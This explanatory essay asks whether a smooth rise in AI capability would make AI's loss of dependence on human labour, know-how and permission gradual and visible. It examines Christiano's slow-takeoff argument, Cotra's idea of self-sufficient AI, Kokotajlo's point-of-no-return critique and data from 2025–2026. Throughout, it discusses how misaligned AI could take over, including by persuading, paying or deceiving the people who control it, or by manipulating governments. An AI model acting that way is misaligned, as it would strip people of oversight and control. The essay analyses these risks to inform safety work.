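# Does continuous AI takeoff imply a gradual and visible loss of AI's dependence on humans?

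## What do AI systems need people for today?

AI systems run on machines that people build, power and repair. Miners dig up the metals, factory workers make the chips, electricians wire the data centres, and investors and governments decide whether any of this work goes ahead. AI risk researchers disagree about what would happen to this dependence if AI kept improving smoothly. Some expect it to fade visibly over years. Others think it could end abruptly, or that AI could gain power over people while still depending on them.

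Dependence here means AI's need for human labour, knowledge or permission to keep running and to grow. It matters because AI could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. The outcome researchers fear most is a takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against people's will, whether or not they survive. Dependence offers some protection against a takeover that kills everyone. The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI which killed everyone today would also doom itself, because nobody would be left to run the power stations or make new chips. This gives an AI a reason to hold back only if it has long-term goals that its survival would help it achieve.

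Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming influence on the world. A takeoff is continuous if capability rises without jumps. It is slow if weaker AI transforms the world well before the most powerful AI arrives, which would give people time to react. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed counting a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

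A continuous takeoff can be fast. Suppose robots do a thousandth of the world's physical work, and the amount they do doubles every month. Their output grows by a little over 2% a day, without a sudden jump. After nine months they do about half as much work as the whole world does now, and after ten months about as much. If the doubling took ten years instead of a month, the same growth would take a century. Both takeoffs are continuous, but only the slower one leaves time to hold elections, pass new laws and reconsider.

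### The AI production stack

The AI production stack is everything needed to build and run AI, from mines and power plants to chip factories and data centres. Globaia's interactive map, *AI chain*, marks about 400 of these sites.

The AI supply chain starts with mines and refineries, where people operate the diggers and furnaces and fix them when they break. Most of what these sites produce goes to customers outside AI. The IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025) estimates that data centres could reach 2% of world demand for copper and silicon, and more than a tenth for gallium, a metal used in some chips. China refines 80–90% of the world's silicon, gallium and rare earths. So AI relies on a few places for some materials, and on huge industries that would exist without it for others.

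Manufacturers next need wafers, the thin discs on which they build chips. The University of Illinois' *AI hardware* describes the process. Makers slice a silicon crystal, often 30 centimetres across and a metre or more long, into very smooth discs. They coat a disc with a light-sensitive material, weaken parts of the coating with focused light, wash those parts away and treat the silicon underneath. They repeat this with new patterns until the layers form working circuits. Even simple-sounding inputs come from far apart. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC uses diamond saws from Japan and sand from Brazil and North Carolina, according to the Society for Linguistic Anthropology's *Pay no attention to those engineers behind the curtain* (2025).

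Lithography systems print the patterns. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV systems. ASML has more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025. It sold 535 systems that year, but its staff also maintain older ones, since about 95% of the systems it has sold in the last thirty years are still in use. According to ASML's *Annual Report 2025*, its support engineers now use AI in the field to diagnose machines and plan maintenance. This makes the engineers faster but doesn't yet replace their visits.

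Chip factories, or fabs, are probably the most automated part of the stack. Turning a wafer into finished chips can take six months and hundreds of steps. At TSMC, which makes chips for other companies to sell, an automated system carries wafers around the fab, the equipment-scheduling software has AI built in, and managers are bringing in robots. TSMC still had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025, including 44,690 professionals and 24,917 technicians.

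TSMC shipped 16% more wafers in 2025 than in 2024, while its workforce grew by 8%. It therefore shipped more wafers per employee, as one would expect from automation. The number of technicians grew by only 2%, but the number of professionals grew by 10%. One year is weak evidence, and shipments also depend on how busy the fabs are, but the figures show how a company can need less labour per chip without needing fewer people.

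AI systems also need people to supply their electricity. People run the plants that supply the grid, others make the spare parts, and expansion requires electricians. *The $80 Billion Dependency*, a newsletter article from The Scaffold, relays a warning from Google that a shortage of electrical workers could hold back AI infrastructure in the United States. The article projects that American data centres will need over 80 gigawatts by 2030, up from 25 in 2024. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, data centre builders could for two decades use power infrastructure left over from the decline of American industry. Growth on the projected scale requires building more, which for now takes more construction workers.

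In data centres, technicians install servers, replace failed parts and keep the cooling going. Graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, also wear out after about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts. If every worker vanished, a grid failure could stop a data centre at once, whereas the loss of the chip factories would reduce computing capacity over years, as processors failed and could not be replaced.

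Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, guesses that tens of millions of people are necessary to sustain today's AI systems. She gives this number in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a published conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who doesn't dispute it. For scale, TSMC and ASML together employ about 135,000 people, little more than 1% of ten million. Cotra wants someone to map the stack in detail and track the number over time. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, points out that the chips and energy behind AI are difficult to separate from the rest of the economy. It is unclear, for example, whether the count should include only the miners or also the people who feed them.

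As an alternative to headcount, Cotra suggests in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, measuring how much a sector's output would fall if all the people were removed. In every major sector, she writes, the answer is and has always been 100%. In her example, farming, yields would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machines, but without people the machines would sit idle and the harvest would be zero. The share of work that machines do is therefore a poor guide to whether they could manage alone. By the same reasoning, AI could do most of the work in a chip factory and still be unable to run it without people.

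### Labour, know-how and permission

The people in the stack supply different things, and AI could stop needing one of them long before the others.

AI systems most obviously need people for labour, because somebody has to be there to do each job and the jobs are scattered. Lee's examples are mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. If a robot can do 99% of a task at a mine in Chile but needs a person for the last 1%, a person still has to be at that mine. Lee therefore thinks AI could still need a great many people even at high rates of automation.

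Know-how is knowledge that particular people hold and have never fully written down. Lee imagines that every employee in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. The rest of humanity could supply plenty of workers, but Lee thinks they might need decades to restart the fabs because they would lack what thousands of people in Taiwan now know, such as which settings stop a given machine from causing a given fault.

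The companies' own reports give Lee some support. TSMC plans its staff development on the principle that 70% of learning comes from experience, 20% from feedback and guidance, and 10% from courses. ASML wants to keep a lithography system from the early 1990s working until at least 2035, and says one obstacle is the loss of expertise as experienced engineers retire. Part of its answer is to recover old documentation and reverse-engineer its own machines.

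China's attempt to build its own EUV machine is a harder test, because the government wants it badly. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had a prototype. One of its sources, quoted in heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*, said this would have been impossible without the knowledge of engineers hired away from ASML. The team also had parts from older ASML systems. Still, according to TrendForce (2025), which cites the same reporting, the prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The official target for chips was 2028, but 2030 looked more realistic. So a fairly small group of people can carry know-how with them, but turning it into production still takes years. Western chip designers mostly send their designs to TSMC rather than try to replicate what it knows, according to Epoch AI, a research group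 that tracks the AI industry.

Cotra has two replies to the argument from know-how. Companies could train AI on the specialised tasks, because automating them would be profitable. Or AI could become good enough at learning that it reads the textbooks, does the job badly at first and improves by trial and error. The first reply is strongest for the fabs, where the money is, and weaker for the thousands of obscure suppliers further up the supply chain. The second would cover them all, but AI would have to show that it can learn this way on real machines, where mistakes waste time and material. Lee himself accepts that AI could stop needing people's know-how before it stops needing their physical labour. He imagines workers with cameras and earpieces following an AI's instructions, and thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots could replace the workers. How many people AI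 would need in such a world is disputed.

Permission differs from AI's other needs because people can withhold it however capable AI becomes. Investors can decline to fund AI infrastructure, though Goldman Sachs expects them to put about $7.6 trillion into it between 2026 and 2031, according to Axios' *Goldman bankers say the next AI boom is in the physical economy* (2026). Governments can restrict exports of the equipment and materials AI depends on. ASML needs an export licence to ship its more advanced machines, and in 2025 China restricted exports of some rare earths before suspending the rules until November 2026 as part of a trade deal. Whoever controls a data centre's power supply or administrator accounts can also shut down what runs there.

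A refusal works only as long as the people refusing can't be replaced. The United States has barred China from buying EUV machines, but Chinese chipmakers still buy less advanced ones, and China accounted for roughly 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of the year, according to a news report carried by Euronext. The ban has also given China a strong reason to build its own EUV machines. The need for human permission can also stop constraining an AI without any advance in robotics, if the AI persuades, pays or deceives the people who can grant it.

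### Self-sufficient AI

An AI at the far end of the scale would need no people. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines this as a set of AI systems and the physical infrastructure that enables them, such that if every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". The infrastructure includes the chips the AIs run on, the industry that produces and powers those chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry.

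To do without people, AIs would have to repair and eventually replace everything that sustains them. At first they might make more copies of themselves by improving their software so that more of them fit on the same hardware. But those gains would run out, and then they would have to mine quartz, make wafers and chips, and put up buildings and power plants. To keep growing after that, they would need to find new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran short, and invent technology that people never had. Cotra says today's systems can't do this, and forecasts of when AIs could do it differ by decades. Whether industry could be made much simpler for them is a separate question.

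Cotra's definition depends on deployment as well as capability. An AI that could run every part of the stack if people let it would probably not meet it while people still built and maintained the power plants. If everyone died, the AI might be unable to build and deploy robots fast enough to save the grid. Cotra counts the deployment condition as an advantage of the definition. She expects AI companies, fabs and their suppliers to race to automate as soon as AI can do the work, and thinks that anyone who doubts this disagrees with her about the future rather than about terminology.

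The definition doesn't cover whether AIs need people's permission to operate, because it describes a world without people. An AI population could therefore be self-sufficient while people still owned the data centres and could switch them off. Conversely, Cotra finds it plausible that AI could take over the world and keep control while still needing people for key physical tasks. No one can observe self-sufficiency directly, because that would require everyone to die. Cotra expects a period in which AIs do most of the research, robots are common and people still do odd jobs throughout the stack, but nobody is sure how hard those people would be to replace.

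## Why might slow AI progress make the loss of dependence gradual and visible?

Today's AI depends on people, and the hopeful argument is that it will lose this dependence gradually. If AI improves smoothly, companies will deploy weaker systems before they have stronger ones. The weaker systems will change the economy, and people will have years of warning before any AI could overpower them or survive without them. Much of this argument comes from a 2018 essay by Christiano, but in November 2026 he warned of a high risk of takeover within three years.

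### A slightly worse AI comes first

In 2018 many AI safety researchers expected a fast takeoff, in which a small group makes a breakthrough and soon has an AI far stronger than anything else in the world. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slow takeoff was more likely. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. The slightly worse AI would still transform the world, because it would bring growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great.

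If AI progress is slow, the most powerful AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already changed. Christiano expected "crazy stuff" to be happening by then and thought everyone would probably be alarmed. Whoever built the most powerful AI would also face rivals with AI nearly as good, which would make it harder for the builder, or the AI, to overpower everyone else.

The step most open to doubt is that a slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect. Chimpanzees seem to be a counterexample, because their brains are much like ours but they don't build power stations. Christiano replied that evolution didn't select chimps for making technology or doing science, so a small change to their brains could greatly improve those abilities. AI companies, by contrast, do try to make their systems useful, so if a simple change would make a product ten times better, they will probably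 find it early.

The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* covers a debate between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects a much more abrupt takeoff. It illustrates Christiano's reply with a company that designs good products for years but forgets to hire anyone to sell them. When the company opens a sales department, sales jump overnight. This jump is possible only because the managers missed an obvious way to make money, and AI companies have strong incentives not to miss such opportunities.

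Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improving AI. An AI that is great at designing better AI could set off runaway growth, but a mediocre one would come first and speed up research only somewhat. He expected growth to run away eventually but doubted that it would do so without passing through the rates in between.

History gives this some support. Britain's output rose smoothly through the Industrial Revolution, and chess programs, ships and computers all improved gradually. Christiano himself called nuclear weapons the biggest exception. These examples are limited evidence, because AI differs from all of them and each side can choose the ones that support its view. But they suggest that useful forerunners are common, and the first half of the argument depends only on that.

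### The four-year test

Christiano wanted a definition of "slow" that people could check. He expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled in one year, and to double over eight years before it first doubled in two.

World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing at a little under 3% a year. Doubling in eight years would require growth of about 9% a year, in four years 19%, in two years 41% and in one year 100%. In a slow takeoff, the world economy would therefore grow several times faster than it does today before it reached the most extreme rates. Christiano contrasted this with a fast takeoff, in which growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% "without stopping at 30%", in a passage that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss.

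Christiano chose output because he thought it was a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages. Among its many effects, incredibly powerful AI would make the world produce much more. The link to military strength is plausible because an AI that could design and build better weapons could probably also design and build better factories, and its owners would want the money. Critics doubt that output is a good indicator because AI might become dangerous without first raising it. Christiano thought that "merely very powerful" AI might bring growth of, say, 50% a year, probably years rather than months before growth reached 100%.

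He set the threshold so that a fast takeoff would break with historical precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, looked for past exceptions for AI Impacts. One candidate was the 300 years after 1300, when world output doubled although it had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. But output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, and it had already doubled once within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, so Kokotajlo judged that this was not technically an exception.

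Passing the test wouldn't guarantee four years of warning, because output could double in four years by growing at today's rate for three of them and by 84% in the last. People would then see about a year of obvious change.

The test also measures growth, whereas the hopeful argument requires AI to have a large share of the economy. Suppose output rises from 100 to 200 in four years but would have reached only 112 without AI. AI would then account for 88 of the 200, or 44%. But much of that could come from people working with AI. For example, the 44% would include the extra chips from a factory that doubled its output with AI's help but would still stop without its technicians.

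### The argument in six premises

Christiano's essay is about growth and power. To reach a conclusion about AI's dependence on people, the hopeful argument needs a few more steps:

1. AI capability rises without jumps.
2. Companies and governments deploy weaker systems widely before stronger ones arrive.
3. AI therefore accounts for a large share of world output before a takeover is possible.
4. AI can't take over until it no longer needs people.
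5. AI can't stop needing people until it runs most of the economy.
6. People would see this coming in time to respond.

The strongest part of the argument is the amount of physical work needed to make AI self-sufficient. By Cotra's guess, tens of millions of people sustain AI today, and it would have to replace them. Building, shipping and installing the robots to do this would show up in company accounts and employment figures, and people living near mines would see the change. A government that objected could step in while people still ran the power plants.

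The argument can also hold if some premises are false. If capability jumps, or companies keep their best systems to themselves, AI would still need to run most of the economy before a takeover, provided premises 4 and 5 are true. If AI could take over while it still needed people, smooth progress and wide deployment might still transform the economy first. But the argument can't do without premise 6, because the size of AI's share of output makes little difference if people don't notice, or notice too late to act.

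Christiano defended the first three premises, although he wrote about growth and military capability rather than AI's share of output. His prediction that people would already be alarmed is part of the sixth. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, people could use the time to test AI systems slightly below human level, see how the systems respond, and bring governments on board, without having to get everything right in advance. The essay also predicts a muddled process, with many companies and governments competing and nobody able to steer. Christiano didn't think a slow takeoff was safe, and in *What failure looks like* (2019) he described how people could lose control without any sudden jump.

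*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* builds on the idea that a slow takeoff gives people more time. It reconstructs an argument that its two authors associate with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. On this view, time during a takeoff is more valuable than time before it because people can learn from the AI systems around them, so it could make sense to start sooner if that made the takeoff slower. The argument relies heavily on premise 6, since the extra time has value only if people use it.

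The two premises about dependence come from outside Christiano's essay. AI Impacts comes close to premise 4 when it argues that an AI that killed everyone today would doom itself, but this argument applies only to takeovers in which nobody survives. Lee's remarks about mines and telephone poles support premise 5, because they suggest that AI would have to automate nearly every kind of physical work before it could manage without humans. Cotra would probably reject premise 4, since she thinks AI could plausibly take over before becoming self-sufficient.

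### How the odds have changed

Even Christiano, the best-known defender of the slow view, thought there was a substantial chance of a fast takeoff, which would give the world less warning than a slow one. Around the time of the 2021 debate, he put that chance at about a third, and gave 10–20% to a takeoff as abrupt as Yudkowsky imagined. Kokotajlo put the chance of a fast takeoff at 70%, or about 85% if it was defined by the four-year test. Yudkowsky called it "massively overdetermined" that no four-year doubling would come first.

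By 2026 he was much more worried about the near future. In September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenAI. According to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026), he wrote at the time that rapid acceleration could lead to an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

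Two months later, Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto, in a series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. He opened the first, which *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes at length, by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and that a person trying to stop them would do no better than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought many people would be reasonably likely to die during a takeover or soon after.

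He gave more figures in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published that month as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes another estimate. The numbers are easy to confuse because they cover different events and depend on different assumptions about what developers do.

| Event | Assumption | Christiano's estimate | Source |
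|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover within three years | Developers go as fast as they can | "something like a coin flip" | Wells |
| Takeover within one year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% | Patel |
| Takeover within one year | Developers take no precautions that would slow them much | Significantly more than 10% | Patel |
| Death, enslavement or collateral damage from misaligned AI ends a person's normal life within one year | None stated | "maybe 20 percent" | Wilkins |
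| Superintelligence within one year | Development stays on its current path | Perhaps one third | Patel |

Superintelligence here means AI much better than humans at almost everything. The 20% is higher than the 10% at least partly because it covers more, such as an AI doing a great deal of damage in a failed attempt to take over. Wilkins applies the coin flip to "the next year or so", but in Wells's fuller account it covers three years.

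These are one person's judgements, and there are no past takeovers to check them against. Still, Christiano wasn't alone in revising his views that month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR investigation into how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). More than half of the speed-up was probably due to AI doing AI research, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

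Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if that acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound is very uncertain, since an unforeseen bottleneck could appear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano explained his change of mind by citing METR's work and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

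Other forecasters still disagree, though perhaps less than before. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil how likely it was that an intelligence explosion before 2029 would make AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil put it at about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and also covers many sceptics. Even a 20% chance is high for an event that would leave governments at most about two years to prepare.

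### Does Christiano still expect the economy to change first?

Christiano's new figures are about superintelligence and takeover. They don't update the one-in-three chance he once gave to a fast takeoff, or strictly contradict it, because superintelligence could exist for some time before output doubled in a year, and a four-year doubling could still come first. But he proposed the test because he expected the world to look very different already when the most powerful AI arrived. Output is not close to doubling in four years, so if superintelligence came within a year, growth of 50% would have to begin almost at once for that expectation to hold.

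Christiano now takes a much faster sequence seriously. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that in one of the Toronto lectures he described how AI could go from relatively moderate effects to being superhuman in just a few months. In 2018 he had expected a gap of years between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him telling Patel there was "very little chance" of a transition that "looks smooth". So in the scenarios that worry him most, he probably no longer expects the economy to change first. He may still expect it in the others, since his odds imply about a two-thirds chance that superintelligence takes longer than a year.

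In 2018, Christiano predicted that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it, and METR's findings fit that prediction. But his main short-term worry is that companies are automating AI development itself, which can speed up progress without any change in mines or power plants. He also argues that an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have little chance of competing with it or controlling it. This is a problem for the hopeful argument, because capability could rise smoothly (premise 1) while wide deployment lagged far behind (premise 2).

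His definition of takeover also gives a reason to doubt premise 4. It requires that people can't stop the AI systems, but not that the systems can manage without people, just as a general may command an army without being able to fire a gun or cook a meal.

Christiano also doubts that people are ready to respond. He told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong. In Toronto he said that "our brakes are not good enough" and that developers should slow down now, until they have built the means to slow down later. He is especially concerned about security, because a rival could steal the technology and race ahead while a more careful developer paused. He estimates that fixing security would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve. AI might go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in less time.

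## Would AI transform the economy before it became dangerous?

It might not. The hopeful argument assumes that companies and governments deploy weaker AI widely (premise 2), and that AI therefore produces a large share of world output before a takeover is possible (premise 3). Both premises depend on timing, because AI could improve smoothly and still become dangerous before businesses have had time to put it to use. In 2025 and 2026, AI's scores on hard tests rose much faster than its measurable effect on output or jobs.

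### Growth and danger follow capability at different speeds

Kokotajlo has argued for years that economic growth is a poor guide to how close the danger is. He cares about the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to prevent an AI takeover. That point could come well before the takeover, perhaps when a company deploys a misaligned AI that nobody later manages to remove.

Faster growth and the point of no return would each require certain AI abilities, and each would follow those abilities after some delay. Suppose AI learns to run factories in 2030 and to manipulate governments in 2032. If building the robots takes five years and winning over the politicians takes one, the point of no return comes in 2033 and the growth in 2035, even though AI gained the ability needed for growth first.

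Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI might become dangerous before it transforms the economy. To speed up the whole economy, companies have to design and test new products and robots, build factories and displace established competitors. Political and military victories can be quicker. For example, Hernán Cortés took only two years to conquer Mexico. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace office workers, but it could still be the power behind a political faction. A misaligned AI might not even have to defeat anyone if it could persuade leaders to go on ignoring the people who warn about it, as many respected people would already be advising.

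One of Kokotajlo's scenarios is directly relevant to premise 2. In a cold war between great powers, governments might keep the best AI for themselves. This AI could speed up economic growth but wouldn't, because nobody else could buy it.

Kokotajlo also thinks Christiano's four-year test could give the wrong answer in either direction. In one scenario, a government takes over the main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. The AI soon outmanoeuvres its opponents but is too expensive to change the economy quickly, so output still doubles over four years before it doubles in one. In the other, profitable weaker systems have already alarmed everyone and caused small failures that people could learn from, but factories and robots take so long to build that growth then jumps from 3% to 300%. He would call the second takeoff slow because people had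 the kind of warning that matters.

These scenarios show that the point of no return could come before or after economic growth takes off. Kokotajlo's view that it will probably come first is a judgement about which scenarios are likely, and he accepts that it could come years after growth takes off.

Kokotajlo says he once discussed this with Christiano, who still expected growth to come first because AI products would have far shorter development cycles than earlier products. Companies could therefore deploy an AI and speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better version arrived. This is plausible for software, since a company can send a new model to all its customers on the day it is ready. But if customers take a year to make good use of a model and a much better one arrives every three months, they will always be about four versions behind. Christiano's reply therefore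 works only if AI shortens deployment about as much as it shortens AI research.

### European conquest came before industrial growth

Kokotajlo's main historical example is European colonialism. He writes that by 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans from ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and world economic growth didn't really pick up until about 1850. On this reading, it was clear by 1700 which part of the world would dominate, and people elsewhere could do little about it. Christiano has compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo replies that, if so, something like the conquests should also come before the growth.

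Christiano objected that growth was already unusual by then. He noted that the UK's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. The world's population grew by only about 0.09% a year in the earlier period. Kokotajlo answered that, in his figures for world output, an observer could first have suspected a new era of growth in 1700. But he conceded that the example supported him less than he had thought. He had also warned against relying on it heavily, because others could choose different analogies and it isn't clear what in colonial history corresponds to misaligned AI.

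This disagreement is partly about how sensitive the measurement is. Growth of 0.39% a year was fast for its time, but few people alive then could have noticed it. A modern statistician would notice much smaller changes in AI's effects, but only by looking at the right figures.

The conquests also show that power can change hands without a change in total output. An army that seizes a silver mine changes who owns the silver without adding to the world's supply. An AI, or people using one, could likewise take control of existing factories and weapons while world output stayed flat. But a takeover that comes before growth could still come with warning, just as people in Mexico could see that Cortés had arrived.

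### How smooth growth can look sudden

A simple model shows how quickly AI output would have to grow to leave little economic warning. Christiano has used a version of it to explain his test. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 1, while AI output starts tiny and grows by a factor of *g* every year.

If AI output is *a* at the start of a year, total output rises that year from 1 + *a* to 1 + *ga*. For the total to double, 1 + *ga* must equal 2(1 + *a*), which gives *a* = 1/(*g* − 2). AI's share of total output is then *a*/(1 + *a*), or 1/(*g* − 1).

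If AI output triples every year, the economy's first one-year doubling starts when AI produces half of all output. With tenfold annual growth, it starts when AI's share is only 11%.

| Time | AI's share if its output triples yearly | Total output | AI's share if its output grows tenfold yearly | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years before the doubling starts | 1.2% | 1.01 | 0.001% | 1.00 |
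| 3 years before | 3.6% | 1.04 | 0.01% | 1.00 |
| 2 years before | 10% | 1.11 | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| 1 year before | 25% | 1.33 | 1.2% | 1.01 |
| The doubling starts | 50% | 2.00 | 11% | 1.13 |
| The doubling ends | 75% | 4.00 | 56% | 2.25 |

If AI output triples each year, total output grows by about 98% in the four years before the one-year doubling starts. That is just short of a slow takeoff, but a little growth in human output would make up the difference. If AI output grows tenfold each year, total output rises by only 12.5% over the same period. With human output growing by 3% a year, takeoff is slow if AI output grows by no more than a little over threefold a year.

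Both paths are smooth, but on the tenfold path AI is still only about 1% of the economy a year before the doubling starts. It has added about 1% to output over the previous year, which could be mistaken for growth in an ordinary good year. Output then grows by 11% the next year and 100% the year after. AI Impacts found only two apparent precedents for an acceleration that fails the test in this way, both before 3000 BC.

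When Christiano discussed this model, he thought the output of general AI systems was already growing more than threefold a year. He had raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff, as the four-year test defines it, from 30% to 40–50%. Almost all of this was in scenarios close to the dividing line between fast and slow, and he gave the most abrupt scenarios less than 10%.

The model leaves out how people and AI help each other. A programmer with an AI assistant may finish twice as much work, even if the assistant alone would finish nothing usable. Economists call such inputs complements. If AI and people are complements, weak AI raises output well before it can replace anyone, and later growth is slower because the tasks AI can't do hold back the rest. Christiano thought that even modest complementarity would slow a takeoff significantly. He saw perhaps a 30% chance that AI's trouble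 with long tasks alone would make the takeoff clearly slow. One critic replied that complementarity would be too weak to matter, because a process that includes a person can go only as fast as that person, which gives companies a strong reason to automate it completely.

Suppose making a product takes ten hours of work, and every year AI takes over one of those hours at almost no cost. The workers it displaces move to the remaining tasks. Output rises from 1 to 1.1 after one year, 1.25 after two, 2.5 after six, 5 after eight and 10 after nine. This is a slow takeoff, because output doubles over four years, between years two and six, before it first doubles in one year. By year nine AI does 90% of the work but still can't make a single product without people, so in this example premise 3 is true while AI remains entirely dependent on human labour.

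The change in the example is gradual only because AI takes over the tasks one at a time. If a single improvement let AI take over all nine hours of work within a year, output would jump tenfold. A smooth rise in general ability could cause such a jump if many tasks needed roughly the same level of ability.

### Why adoption takes time

Whether AI's output can keep up with its abilities depends on how quickly companies adopt it. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes the sequence economists often associate with general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. The technology gets better and cheaper, then companies invest in it and adopt it, and productivity and employment change measurably only after that.

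An AI that can do an isolated task must still be integrated with a company's own systems before it can replace a whole workflow. Integration is often expensive, and outsiders can't easily observe its cost. The company also pays each time it uses the AI. The price of computing power has fallen steeply, but memory chips have become a constraint. Even a big improvement on one task may do little for a company if the delay is elsewhere. If programmers write code twice as fast but testers don't speed up, customers may not get the product any sooner.

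The economist Cowen (2025) argues in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* that regulation and reluctance to change will also slow AI's economic effects. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the US drug regulator would still have to approve them, so the rate of approval would limit the gains. Much of the economy consists of government or subsidised organisations that adopt new tools slowly, and their share tends to grow as other sectors become more productive. Cowen also thinks that the weakest contributor often limits the pace when people and AI work together, and that people will soon be the weakest. He expects AI to spread faster than electricity, which arguably took up to forty years, and guesses that it will raise annual growth by half a percentage point.

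A new technology can make measured productivity fall at first. Suppose a company with 100 workers takes ten of them off their usual jobs to redesign the business around AI. Its measured output drops by about 10%. Their work is valuable, but the statistics mostly don't count it. After the redesign, the ten return to their jobs and everyone produces more. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape of the graph. Soto and colleagues say that measured gains from general-purpose technologies have historically lagged investment by years. Early productivity figures could therefore look disappointing even for a very powerful AI.

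Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, take the argument further. They believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue. Even so, they consider growth above 10% a year in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. They accept that standard economic models allow explosive growth, since automation can remove labour as a bottleneck. But they think this requires several conditions to hold together:

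- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates, instead of shifting their spending to scarce goods or personal services.
- Someone has the money to buy the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- AI also automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

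They have bet money that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

If Moll and Imas are right, AI could become extraordinarily capable while the economy grew at 4 or 5% a year. That should reassure anyone worried about sudden unemployment, but it weakens premise 3, because the economic transformation that was supposed to warn people would come after the capabilities they needed warning about.

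The answer depends largely on whether the same obstacles would slow a takeover. An AI that needed new factories and millions of robots to take over would have to wait for them to be built, but one that could gain power through hacking, money or persuasion wouldn't have to wait for a hospital to reorganise its wards or a regulator to approve a drug. Slow adoption therefore has mixed effects on the hopeful argument, because it keeps AI dependent on human labour for longer but also weakens the economic warning.

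### AI and the economy in 2025 and 2026

AI's abilities improved greatly in these two years. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Just over a year later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3%. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026 it was 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

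AI companies' revenue also rose very fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the run rates (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest developers by this measure. The total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic reported a run rate of $81 billion as of October 31 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts OpenAI's at about $70 billion in November. Together that is roughly $150 billion, five times the figure at the start of the year.

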